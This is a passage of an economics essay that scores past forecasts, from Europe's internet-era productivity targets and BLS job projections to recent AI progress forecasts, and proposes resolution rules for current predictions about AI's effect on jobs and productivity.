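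**Regulation.** Shops and warehouses must follow many local rules. The European Commission's survey suggests that planning laws and barriers to new businesses may have prevented European retailers from using the technology fully. For example, a computerised supply system is worth less to a chain that can't build large stores. The survey also cites research by Gust and Marquez, who found that heavy regulation, especially of labour markets, had slowed the adoption of IT in several European countries.

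However, the same survey gives reason to doubt that regulation explains most of the gap. The Commission had estimated that bringing Europe's overall level of regulation into line with America's between 2003 and 2010 would raise labour productivity by only 0.2% a year, a quarter of the 0.8-point difference. But the estimate was based on an economy-wide index, which could easily miss the effect of a planning rule that matters a lot, but only to supermarkets.

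**Management.** To separate the effect of being in America from the effect of being run by Americans, Bloom and colleagues compared workplaces in the United Kingdom owned by American multinationals with those owned by other multinationals or by British firms. All of them operated under British laws and had British customers and workers. The data came from the official statistics office and included 21,746 annual observations from 1995 to 2003.

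In industries that used IT heavily, workplaces with 10% more IT capital per worker produced about 0.5% more per worker if they were American-owned and about 0.1% more if they were not. These figures are adjusted for other inputs and for lasting differences between workplaces. In other industries, American-owned workplaces had no significant advantage.

The researchers compared workplaces before and after takeovers to check whether American firms had simply bought the British workplaces that were already best at using computers. The workplaces that American firms later bought had shown no sign of being unusually good at using IT. Their returns to IT increased after the takeover, but only in the second and third years. The sample is small, with 261 observations from before the takeovers, and the difference between American and other foreign buyers is not quite conclusive. If there were no real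 difference, chance would produce one this large about 7% of the time.

The researchers then investigated what the American owners did differently. In 2006 their interviewers telephoned managers at firms in seven European countries and asked open questions about how they hired, promoted, rewarded and dismissed people. The managers didn't know the interviewers were scoring their answers. American-owned firms scored higher, meaning they promoted people more on performance than on length of service and acted faster on poor performance. These practices accounted for most of the extra output that American firms got from their computers.

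Bloom and colleagues calculated that this advantage could explain about half of the gap in productivity growth. They multiplied American owners' additional return to IT by the 22% annual growth in IT capital, which gave 0.8 percentage points a year in industries that use IT heavily. Those industries employ about half of all workers, so the effect on the whole economy is 0.4 points, compared with a total gap of 0.8 points.

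This is the best evidence for any of the explanations, because it compares firms under the same laws. The evidence is weaker when extended from British workplaces to the American economy, because that assumes an ordinary American firm manages people as well as a multinational successful enough to expand abroad. The management explanation also overlaps with the one about regulation, since labour law affects how easily a firm can dismiss people or change their jobs. It would therefore be wrong to add the half explained by management to the quarter explained by regulation and conclude that only a quarter is unexplained.

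**A small ICT industry.** Europe made fewer computers and chips than America, so it gained less from rapid progress in making them. In the invented economy above, reducing the ICT industry from 5% of output to 3% would lower its contribution to productivity growth from 0.5 points to 0.3. This must explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it. Bloom and colleagues note that productivity accelerated in Europe's ICT industries much as it did in America's, and that Europe fell behind mainly in the industries that used ICT.

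*The Productivity Gap between Europe and the United States* (van Ark, O'Mahoney and Timmer, 2008) attributes the gap to "the slower emergence of the knowledge economy in Europe", including lower investment in ICT. *Productivity and Economic Growth in Europe* (Timmer, Inklaar and colleagues, 2011) uses the term "knowledge economy" to cover workers' skills, ICT capital and total factor productivity. By that definition, the explanation partly restates the slow productivity growth it is meant to explain, because total factor productivity is whatever growth accounting leaves unexplained.

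**Measurement.** Output is harder to measure in services such as banking than in manufacturing, and the American gains were largely in services. If American statisticians adjusted more generously for quality improvements than European ones, some of the gap would be a statistical artefact. Bloom and colleagues cite earlier work that applied the same adjustments to both economies and still found a difference. They are more suspicious of finance, where the 2008 crisis suggested that some of the measured gains might have been illusory, so they left financial firms out of their study. The American record that Europe was trying to match may therefore have been somewhat worse than it looked.

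### Whether the gains were only late

A defender of the programmes could accept all of this but argue that the scoring stops too early. Firms have to redesign jobs, retrain people and abandon old systems before they benefit from a new technology. Until then they bear the costs, so productivity may even look worse. On this view, Europe was simply a few years behind.

The reply was reasonable in 2005. The European Commission named an earlier stage of the transition as one possible reason for Europe's weak results. The United States had experienced a similar delay. According to the Commission's final report on eEurope 2002, American firms bought many computers in the early 1990s with little visible effect on productivity outside the ICT industry. The gains spread only once computers were widely available and connected to each other. The British takeovers show the same delay on a smaller scale.

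By the end of 2002, more than 80% of European companies with over ten employees were using the internet. Even with a ten-year lag, any acceleration in growth or productivity would have begun by around 2012, so there has been plenty of time to see it.

There is little sign that growth sped up. GDP in the EU's current 27 members grew by 2.3% a year between 1995 and 2005, and by 1.3% a year between 2005 and 2025. In the first quarter of 2026, it was only 0.7% higher than a year earlier. The most promising period was from 2005 to 2007, when growth reached 3.4% a year, but employment was also rising quickly then, and the boom ended in the financial crisis.

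GDP is an imperfect test because growth in output per hour can speed up while GDP growth slows, if people work fewer hours. But European productivity could have matched America's earlier growth rate of 2.2% a year over the two decades since 2005 only if total hours worked had fallen by about 16%. The employment rate among people aged 20 to 64 was about 70% in both 2007 and 2015, so a fall that large is very unlikely. The GDP figures are therefore consistent with a modest improvement in productivity, but not with a surge like America's.

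Europe's growth remained below its late-1990s rate even in the years between crises. From 2013 to 2019 it was 2.1% a year, about the same as from 2000 to 2007. A defender of the forecasts could argue that crises hid the gains, since Europe had a financial crisis, a debt crisis and a pandemic in less than 15 years. The years from 2013 to 2019 are a fairer test because they fall between the worst of these shocks, and their low starting point raises the measured growth rate.

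Europe may also have lost some of the gains by waiting. According to Bloom and colleagues, American productivity growth began to look more normal after 2005, as IT prices stopped falling so quickly. If cheaper equipment had driven much of the American surge, a country that reorganised ten years later would get a smaller boost.

The internet may still have helped European productivity, since growth might have been lower without it and the population was ageing. In 2005 the European Commission warned that ageing alone would reduce potential growth to about 1¼% by 2040 if governments did not reform. Actual growth has averaged 1.1% a year since 2007, although that includes two deep recessions. But the forecast that Europe's growth would visibly speed up failed. Anyone who still expects a delayed surge, from the internet or from AI, should say how long the delay will be and how large the surge,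 because otherwise no result could count against the forecast.

The final report on eEurope 2002 deserves some credit for warning that such gains would need a long process of reorganisation. The evidence from American-owned firms, published nine years later, supports the claim that reorganisation was needed. But the report didn't say how long the process would take or how many firms would go through it, and a plan to connect schools and households could do little about either.

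## Comparing the record with other forecasts that have been checked

By 2008 the European Union had achieved about half the increase in employment it was aiming for, and the forecast shortage of 1.6 million IT specialists had not occurred. Whether this record is poor depends on how accurate similar forecasts were. The closest comparison is the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which projects American employment ten years ahead and later checks the projections' accuracy. Its statisticians had no programme to promote, and several of their projections cover the years of the Lisbon Strategy.

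### How BLS projects jobs

Every two years, BLS takes the Census Bureau's population projections for 136 groups and multiplies each by the share of the group it expects to be working or looking for work. The total is its projection of the labour force. BLS then uses an economic model to project GDP and total employment. It divides the jobs among about 300 industries, and each industry's jobs among occupations, allowing for changes in the kinds of workers the industry hires.

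An early error can therefore affect everything that follows, but errors can also cancel. Wyatt (2010), in *Evaluating the 1996–2006 employment projections*, found that BLS had projected a 2006 labour force of 148.9 million, only 1.7% below the actual 151.4 million. Scoring only this total would give BLS too much credit, because two errors partly cancelled. The Census Bureau had underestimated the population aged 16 and over by 7.6 million, mainly because it expected too little immigration. BLS had overestimated the share of those people who would be in the labour force, mainly because it expected women's participation to keep rising, but it peaked in 1999.

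BLS calls its figures projections rather than forecasts because they depend on stated assumptions, chiefly that the economy will be close to full employment in the final year. They are in effect conditional forecasts, and the condition fails if there is a recession around that year.

Other projections of American occupations all derive in some way from BLS's own, so BLS compares its projections with naive baselines. For industries it uses the past trend, and for occupations it assumes that each one keeps its share of all jobs. H. O. Stekler and Rupin Thomas, two outside researchers, had recommended such comparisons in *Evaluating BLS Projections* (2005). They also pointed out that BLS's projections don't form a series from which one could calculate the typical error, so a good or bad result may depend a lot on the decade.

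### The boom years and the core IT workers

The projections for 1996 to 2006 mostly beat the naive models, according to Wyatt, though BLS missed the housing bubble and the rise in oil prices. The projections for 2000 to 2010 did worse. *Evaluation of BLS employment, labor force and macroeconomic projections* (2015) explains that BLS assumed unemployment of 4.0% in 2010, the rate at the top of the boom in 2000, while other government agencies assumed between 4.5% and 5.2%. BLS also expected manufacturing employment to rise slightly, while the Energy Information Administration, a much smaller forecaster of jobs, correctly expected it to fall. American employment was lower in 2010 than in 2000. IDC had made the same mistake in Europe by treating a boom as normal.

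One projection from these years covers almost the same subject as the European forecasts of IT specialists. BLS expected the number of core IT workers in the United States to grow from 1.5 million in 1996 to 2.6 million in 2006. That 73% rise works out at about 5.7% a year, lower than the 8.4% a year that IDC forecast for European demand.

The direction was very probably right, since the share of Americans in highly digital jobs doubled between 2002 and 2010. The size is much harder to score, because the government changed its occupational codes in 1999. Wyatt could include only about half the occupations BLS projected in 1996, and the 2015 evaluation left occupations out altogether.

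The figures for managers show how much new codes can distort a comparison. The government counted 8.3 million managers in 1998 and 5.9 million in 2006, and Wyatt thought a stricter definition was the most likely reason for the drop. If the new codes had shrunk the IT group by the same proportion, the data would have shown 1.84 million jobs even if the projection of 2.6 million had been exactly right. The achieved share would then have been (1.84 − 1.5) / (2.6 − 1.5), or 0.31. The projection has to count as undetermined until someone converts the 2006 jobs back into the old codes.

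The number of computer programmers, one of the occupations in the group, fell from 529,000 in 1999 to 368,000 in 2009, according to BLS. Some programmers may only have changed job title, but a projection for a whole field can evidently come true while one of its main occupations declines.

### Right about direction, wrong about size

The two most recent checks with occupation results are BLS's *Occupational Projections Evaluation* for 2002 to 2012 and its successor for 2014 to 2024. The industry figures come from BLS's *Industry Projections Evaluation* for the same two periods.

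| Measure | 2002 to 2012 | 2014 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Direction right, occupations | 84% of occupations | 86% of occupational groups |
| Direction right, industry sectors | 67% | 69% |
| Projected average growth of occupations | 14.8% | 6.5% |
| Actual average growth of occupations | 0.9% | 12.9% |
| Error in total jobs: BLS, past trend | 13%, 19% | 6%, 13% |
| Total error in the job shares of 22 groups: BLS, unchanged shares | 6.7, 11.1 points | 9.6, 11.5 points |

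The 86% is less impressive than it looks. Only four of the 22 occupational groups shrank between 2014 and 2024, so a forecaster who had predicted growth for all of them would have scored 82%. (The 86% doesn't quite fit BLS's other figures either. With two projected declines and four actual ones, the number of wrong calls has to be even, but 86% of 22 groups implies three.)

BLS projected far too much total growth in the first period and far too little in the second, with achieved shares of 0.06 and 1.98. It attributes the first error to the recession of 2007 to 2009, and the second to the recoveries from that recession and from the pandemic. Because the errors went in opposite directions, a reader can't correct the latest projection, of 3.5% growth from 2025 to 2035, just by moving it up or down.

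The last row of the table excludes total growth and shows only how well BLS predicted which kinds of work would expand. The baseline assumes no change in shares, so its error equals the actual change. Between 2014 and 2024 that was 11.5 percentage points, and BLS's projection missed by 9.6. Its gain over the baseline was 0.17, down from 0.40 in the earlier period. For individual occupations the gain was only 0.07, and BLS was closer than the baseline on 475 of 820.

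BLS says its main purpose is to help people choose careers, and for that the ranking of occupations matters more than the totals. Its ranking for 2002 to 2012 was modestly accurate. It was right 57% of the time about which occupations would grow faster than the economy.

Beating a past trend can also be easy. The trend for construction came from the decade of the housing crash, and extending it gave 3.5 million jobs in 2024. The actual number was 8.2 million. BLS forecast 6.9 million, which was much closer, but almost any forecast that allowed for a recovery would also have beaten the trend.

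The most relevant miss for the European comparison is the information sector, which includes telecommunications and publishing. BLS expected it to employ 4.1 million people in 2012, but it employed 2.7 million, so the projection was 51% too high. Extending the past trend would have given a figure 77% too high. Because the sector shrank, assuming no change would have been more accurate than either. For transport and warehousing, the BLS projection for 2024 was 28% too low, and online shopping is a likely reason.

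### What outside researchers found

Maxim Massenkoff, an economist now at the AI company Anthropic, went back much further in a working paper, *How predictable is job destruction?* (2025). BLS has published career outlooks since 1946, and the paper compares those from the 1940s to the 1990s with what happened to each job. The third of occupations with the best outlooks grew by 57% over the next two decades (about 2.3% a year), and the third with the worst grew by 12% (about 0.6% a year), according to The Indicator from Planet Money's *Which jobs are future-proofed?* (2026).

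Many of BLS's reasons were good. It expected more work for archaeologists because motorway construction would unearth artefacts, and less for barbers when men grew their hair longer. It was too optimistic about telegraph operators, whose decline it thought would probably be too gradual to cause heavy layoffs.

This looks better than the 57% hit rate for 2002 to 2012, but comparing the top third with the bottom third leaves out the occupations in the middle, which are the hardest to rank. Much of the accuracy also came from existing trends. Massenkoff told the programme that the outlook beat a simple extension of past growth only "a little bit". Anthropic wrote in a later study of AI and jobs that the government's forecasts had added little predictive value beyond a straight-line extension of past growth. Atalay, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, thought the projections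 performed well but might improve if BLS incorporated some academic ones.

*How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?* (Heppner, 2024) mainly criticises BLS for understating the total change in the mix of jobs by a factor of two to three, though it finds that BLS often gets the direction right. The worst errors involve technology. BLS projected 23% growth for data scientists, and their number grew by 553%, about 24 times the projected growth. It also expected retail sales jobs to hold steady, but they began to fall after 2014. Heppner wants BLS to publish ranges and to justify any projection that departs from a long trend. The second proposal would have caught BLS's expectation that secretarial work would stabilise after decades of decline, but it might also have discouraged BLS from anticipating real turning points.

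### Occupations called at risk from automation

In 2022 BLS published a check of 27 occupations that well-known books and papers had used as examples of jobs at risk from robots and AI. Their combined employment grew by 7.5% between 2008 and 2018, close to the 7.8% that BLS had projected. BLS found little support for the idea that job losses were accelerating.

The close match hides large errors that cancelled out, much as they did for the 2006 labour force.

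| Occupation | Projected change, 2008 to 2018 | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreters and translators | +22.2% | +49.4% |
| Customer service representatives | +17.7% | +32.0% |
| Labourers and freight movers | −0.8% | +27.5% |
| Reservation and ticket agents | +8.1% | −20.5% |
| Computer programmers | −2.9% | −41.3% |
| Telemarketers | −11.1% | −50.9% |
| All 27 occupations | +7.8% | +7.5% |
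| All jobs in the economy | +10.1% | +6.6% |

BLS gives separate figures for 26 of the 27 occupations. It had the direction right for 16 of them, or 62%, although two of the ten it got wrong hardly changed. On average the 26 grew or shrank by 16%, compared with a projected 10%. That supports Heppner's complaint, though here BLS understated the change by a factor of 1.6 rather than two or three.

The last two rows also show that the occupations at risk grew faster than the rest of the economy, though BLS had expected them to grow more slowly. Anyone who avoided all 27 on the advice of the automation literature would have avoided some of the decade's worst jobs, but also some of its fastest-growing ones.

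The best-known claim in that literature is Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne's estimate that 47% of American jobs were at risk. For jobs to disappear on that scale over twenty years, employment would have to shrink by about a quarter each decade. Only 15% of occupations, with 9% of jobs, declined that fast between 1999 and 2018. The estimate was of what machines could do, not what would happen, so this record doesn't refute it. But exposure estimates like this one have misled readers before. Anthropic's study mentions a prominent attempt to list the jobs that could move abroad, which picked out about a quarter of American jobs. A decade later, employment in most of those jobs had grown healthily.

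The comparison with BLS's projections ends in 2018, and the latest employment figures in the 2022 check are for 2019, before anyone could use today's language models at work. The check is good evidence against the early 2010s predictions of rapid automation, but much weaker evidence about the present.

### Which technology forecasts did best

Forecasts of technology itself have a mixed record. Kott and Perconti found that the military forecasts they checked were mostly accurate, while Luu found that a list of Kurzweil's predictions was mostly false. The results differ partly because researchers score forecasts by such different standards. Studies that apply one standard to many forecasts are more useful for finding out what makes a forecast accurate.

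Fye and colleagues tested nine features of technology forecasts, and only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short horizons were more accurate than long ones. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best for predicting when. Forecasters were about as likely to expect a technology too early as too late. Forecasts from government documents needed more interpretation than others but succeeded about as often, which is somewhat reassuring for scoring the European programmes.

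Computing also seems to be easier to forecast than most technologies. Richard Albright's panel graded the hundred innovations that Kahn and Wiener forecast for the year 2000, and judged about 80% of those in computers and communications correct, compared with fewer than half in each other field. Fye and colleagues found a similar advantage for computers and robotics but couldn't explain it. A plausible reason is that chips improved steadily, which gave forecasters a trend to extend.

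These studies mostly cover forecasts of whether a technology would exist by a given date, so they are weaker evidence about forecasts of how many people would use the internet or how it would affect the economy.

### Recent forecasts of AI

Most people who forecast AI in 2025 got it wrong even though they had a good trend to work from. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions by AI researchers, company leaders, the public and superforecasters, who are people with excellent records of forecasting world events. The superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders promised within six months took six to 18 months.

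The largest errors concerned mathematics. In August 2025 Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that AI would solve 32% of the problems in FrontierMath, a very difficult test, by the end of 2026. AI had solved 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved problem like those of the Millennium Prize. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than that.

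Forecasts of use and revenue were also too low, though by less. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but it assisted with 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies may prove too high.

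Todd scored his own forecasts as well as other people's, but he was fairly strict. For three of his formal predictions, the outcome fell within the range he had given, while two predicted much slower progress than occurred. A bigger limitation is that all the forecasts cover the same 18 months, when progress was unusually fast. If one forecaster underestimated that trend, most of the others did too, so dozens of wrong forecasts may reflect little more than one shared mistake.

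Some forecasts erred in the other direction. AI 2027, a very aggressive scenario, gave the largest AI company $38 billion in annualised revenue for September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Yet AI's estimated pace is slower than the scenario's. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate from about 65% to about 75% of the scenario's pace, and Todd puts it at 70 to 90%.

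*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) is much less favourable to the optimists. By August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had settled five high-profile predictions and marked only one as true, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four misses were that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code by 2025, be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and join the workforce as agents in 2025.

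The two scorings conflict less than they appear to. The Ledger selects the most prominent claims, which tend to be the boldest, while Todd relied largely on numerical forecasts from panels and surveys. The subjects also differ. The Ledger's one success is about what AI can do in a test, and three of its four misses are about how AI would affect people's jobs.

Sceptics who expected the industry to collapse have done badly as well. Luu's *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* examines a November 2024 talk in which Zitron, a prominent critic of AI, called Meta "kind of a dying company". Meta's revenue grew 22% in 2025, and 30% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier.

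### Where the records agree and conflict

The most consistent result is that official forecasters understate how much the mix of jobs will change. BLS did so for data scientists, programmers and warehouse staff, and empirica did so for ICT jobs in Europe. Forecasters have good reason to be cautious because most occupations change slowly, but that caution makes their projections least reliable for the few that technology transforms.

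Promotional forecasts more often overstated the benefits, as IDC did with the shortage and the leaders at Lisbon did with growth. But salesmanship can't be the whole explanation, because BLS had nothing to sell and still overestimated the information sector by half. Its projections for 2010 and 2012 were probably influenced too much by the boom of the 1990s, as IDC's were. After the financial crisis, BLS and empirica both expected too few jobs. The state of the economy when someone makes a forecast may matter as much as who is paying for it.

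The European Commission underestimated how many people would use the internet, and the faster economic growth that was supposed to follow never came. AI has also advanced faster than most people predicted, but most forecasters, Todd included, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Those forecasts cover only 18 months, and America's productivity gains from computers took years to appear, so a correct forecast of "no large effect yet" is very weak evidence about 2030.

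## Restating current AI labour forecasts so that they can be scored

In spring 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* reports that the investment bank Goldman Sachs expects unemployment to rise by about half a percentage point while workers adjust. At least one of these forecasts must be badly wrong. To find out which, and when, we need to extract and label their claims in the same way as the European Commission's claims of 2000.

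### Exposure estimates

Many commonly quoted figures about AI and work are not forecasts. In 2025 the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, found that one in four workers worldwide was in an occupation with some exposure to generative AI (reported in Greathouse, 2026, *AI is breaking the career ladder. We need a career lattice*). The agency thought AI was more likely to transform these jobs than replace them. The one-in-four figure is an estimate of exposure, and it includes no date and no prediction that anything will happen.

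Researchers usually produce such estimates by dividing each occupation into tasks and judging whether AI could help with each one. Eloundou and colleagues had human experts and the language model GPT-4 judge whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes. Some tasks qualify only if someone builds extra software around the model, and the researchers published three versions of their estimate, which count those tasks fully, at half weight or not at all. If an occupation has 20 equally important tasks, of which 5 qualify directly and 8 need extra software, its exposure is 65%, 45% or 25%, depending on the version.

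The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* combines that work with four other sources to sort 831 American occupations into four groups, from low to very high exposure. Three of the five sources estimate what AI could do. The other two come from Anthropic and Microsoft, which sell AI systems and recorded what people use theirs for. BLS warns that its categories do not forecast employment, wages, adoption or productivity, and that low exposure doesn't make an occupation safe. The three estimates assume AI is no more capable than it was in mid-2023, so they are badly out of date.

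Nobody can write a resolution rule for an exposure estimate. A scorer can test whether more exposed occupations grow more slowly than less exposed ones, but that prediction is the scorer's own, so the result should not count for or against the people who made the estimate.

### Jobs lost and jobs created

In August 2025 Goldman Sachs wrote that it remained "skeptical that AI will lead to large employment reductions over the next decade". The publication Transformer groups it with the consulting firm McKinsey, the International Monetary Fund and the World Economic Forum, in whose models AI raises productivity with only a small rise in unemployment along the way. Goldman's forecast of a half-point rise in unemployment is almost impossible to score, because unemployment often moves that much for other reasons. Its statement about the next decade is more useful. Goldman will have been right if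 employment holds up until 2035, whatever AI did, but a large fall would prove it wrong only if AI were shown to be the cause.

McKinsey's newest forecast, *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), estimates that roughly 11 million American workers in declining occupations may need to move to new jobs. The range is 6 to 16 million, depending on how fast firms adopt automation and how that affects demand for labour. Only about one in seven of the workers who have to move could do so with little or no retraining. McKinsey also says the economy "could create more jobs in the next decade" than automation replaces. It advises companies on this kind of reorganisation, so a forecast of a large but manageable upheaval suits its business.

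"May need to" is hard to score because it describes a need, and some of those workers will retire instead of changing occupations. A reasonable substitute is to add up the jobs lost in every occupation that shrinks. This requires figures for detailed occupations, because growth in one occupation can hide losses in another within the same broad group.

### Half of entry-level office jobs

It is fair to score Amodei's prediction as a forecast. He said "could", which suggests potential, but he also said that "this is about to happen", which expresses likelihood. Anthropic sells systems that would do this work, so the forecast also advertises its products, although a warning of mass unemployment could equally lead to regulation that the company would have to follow.

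The two parts of Amodei's claim need separate scores, because half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear without unemployment reaching 10%. The United States has about 170 million jobs, so raising unemployment from 4% to 10% would put roughly 10 million more people out of work. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports about 31.9 million white-collar jobs across all levels of seniority. Losing half of the entry-level ones would put 10 million people out of work only if nearly two-thirds of all white-collar jobs were entry-level. Amodei may have been using a much broader definition of white-collar work, or may have expected the losses to spread to other workers.

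Forecasts of unemployment are easy to score, but forecasts of entry-level jobs are harder because no official series counts those jobs. The nearest substitute is the number of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* tracks using data from the payroll company ADP. Age is an imperfect guide to seniority, but the series is public and existed before most of the forecast period.

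### Official projections

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026), published in August, forecasts that total American employment will grow by 3.5%, from 170.3 million jobs in 2025 to 176.2 million in 2035, compared with 10.9% over the previous decade. BLS expects office and administrative support to lose 752,100 jobs, partly because of AI, which is the largest loss of any major group. It expects computer and mathematical occupations to grow by 7.3% and the number of data scientists by 34.6%.

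BLS assumes full employment in the final year of its projections, so its method can't project mass unemployment, however capable AI becomes. The extra 5.9 million jobs it projects are therefore not evidence that AI won't cause unemployment.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) also assumes that technology and productivity will advance at their historical pace. If AI raised productivity equally in every industry, BLS would project higher output and the same employment. Uneven gains would change the mix of jobs, but BLS says it has no data from which to project them. It adjusts individual occupations where it finds convincing evidence. Most of these adjustments are in computing, the arts and media, business administration and law, according to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*. BLS says its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if technology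 advances much faster than in the past.

The forecasts are conditional on that assumption, so a scorer should set a threshold for when it fails. There would be good reason to say it had failed if output per hour, measured by the same official series for both periods, grew faster over the whole decade than during the American surge of 1995 to 2006. The Congressional Budget Office projected slower growth than in the surge, at 1.6% a year, according to Baker, an economist who writes about the BLS projections.

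Shares of employment are a better test than totals because they depend less on recessions and immigration. The projected loss implies that office support falls from about 11.0% of all jobs to 10.2%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) also makes simpler forecasts of direction. *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34*, from the previous set of projections, lists procurement clerks, credit clerks, legal secretaries and customer service representatives among the occupations BLS expects to shrink. BLS now publishes new projections every year, so scorers have to state which edition they are scoring. BLS has no product to sell, though many students and training agencies rely on its figures.

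### Productivity

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu predicts that AI will add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth over ten years, a total of less than 0.7%, according to *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026). In late 2024 he also estimated that within ten years AI would be ready to take over or heavily aid only about 5% of jobs. He has a scholarly reputation at stake but no obvious commercial interest in low forecasts.

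An effect of 0.07 points a year is too small to detect in national statistics, because ordinary revisions and errors are larger, so the statistics couldn't confirm Acemoglu's exact figure. Large gains could still count against it. If total factor productivity grew half a point a year faster than in the previous decade, and the gains were largest in industries that used AI heavily, it would be very hard to argue that AI had contributed less than 0.07 points.

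High forecasts have the opposite problem, because their authors can explain small gains as a delay unless the forecast has an end date.

### Polls and probabilities

In May 2026 the Clark Center at the University of Chicago asked a panel of American economists whether AI would lead to "a substantial increase in the unemployment rates in advanced countries" within ten years. Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026) reports the results, weighted by the economists' confidence. Almost two-thirds were uncertain, a quarter disagreed and fewer than 10% agreed. But more than half thought AI would hurt the earning potential of substantial numbers of high-skilled workers, and 13% disagreed.

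The first result, less than 10%, is the share of economists who agreed, not the probability they gave to much higher unemployment. If every member of the panel had thought there was a 40% chance of much higher unemployment, all of them might have answered "uncertain". The poll also sets no threshold for "substantial". It is a good record of expert opinion, but it is hard to score as a forecast. The economists could make it easier to score by stating the probability that average unemployment in the advanced economies will be at least two points higher in May 2036 than in May 2026.

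The AI Futures Project does state probabilities. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only its AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Three months earlier, the one who expected the AI researcher soonest had given a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029.

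The biggest reason for the change was an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI. Even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They then used several methods to project the arrival date. Keeping only the model runs that matched METR's estimate gave a median of February 2027. Extending the trend in how much developers say AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028, though they warn that such self-reports may be too optimistic.

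The project campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development, and short timelines make the case for a pause more urgent. Its members may also be campaigning because they believe the timelines.

The forecast is hard to score because its definition depends on a choice that no company is likely to face. A panel could compare the two kinds of team on the same research projects, but only if a company gave it access. The forecast is also about what AI can do, so even if it comes true, office workers may keep their jobs for some time while employers reorganise.

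| Claim | Label | Due | Proposed resolution rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in four workers is in an exposed occupation (International Labour Organization) | Exposure estimate | None | None can be written |
| Unemployment reaches 10–20% (Amodei) | Forecast | Mid-2030 | True if US unemployment averages at least 10% over any three months before July 2030 |
| Half of entry-level white-collar jobs disappear (Amodei) | Forecast | Mid-2030 | True if employment at ages 22–25 in the most exposed 40% of occupations falls to half its spring 2025 level in the ADP data |
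| No large fall in employment due to AI (Goldman Sachs) | Forecast | August 2035 | True if the US employment rate at ages 25–54 is no more than two points below its August 2025 level; otherwise, investigate the cause |
| 6 to 16 million workers need new occupations (McKinsey) | Conditional forecast | About 2036 | Add up US job losses in all shrinking occupations from 2026; true if the total is in the range |
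| Office support loses 4.0% of its jobs (BLS) | Conditional forecast | 2035 | Compare its share of US jobs with the projected 10.2%; the condition fails if output per hour grows faster than it did from 1995 to 2006 |
| AI adds less than 0.07 points a year to total factor productivity growth (Acemoglu) | Forecast | About 2035 | False if US growth is half a point above the previous decade's and the gains are concentrated in heavy users of AI; otherwise undetermined |
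| AI substantially raises unemployment (Clark Center poll) | Poll of opinion | May 2036 | None as worded |
| AI can replace the best human researchers (AI Futures Project) | Conditional forecast | End of 2027 | An outside panel, named in advance, compares AI alone with a top team without AI; void if leading companies halt training for three months |
| AI can automate all white-collar work, 35–65% (AI Futures Project) | Conditional forecast with a probability | End of 2027 | A similar panel tests a fixed list of office jobs; use the Brier score |

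The two-point, half-point and three-month thresholds are judgement calls. They should be settled now, while nobody knows which forecasters they will favour.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed evidence of an effect on jobs comes from American payrolls. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month at firms that stayed in ADP's records from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into fifths by exposure to AI, using Eloundou and colleagues' ratings, and compared employment with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT was released.

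Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so there was no widespread loss of jobs. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. The researchers therefore say that employment in the exposed group is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed group (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Nearly half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it does not mean that 19% of the jobs disappeared.

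The gap was 15% in July 2025, so it has widened by four percentage points in eleven months. News reports of the earlier version gave a decline of 13%, which came from a different calculation that adjusted for changes affecting whole firms. Comparing that 13% with today's 19% overstates how fast the gap is growing.

Firms mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising where people mostly use it to help with their own work. The gap remained when the researchers left out technology firms and computer occupations, and it kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. These are good reasons to suspect that AI was a cause of the declines.

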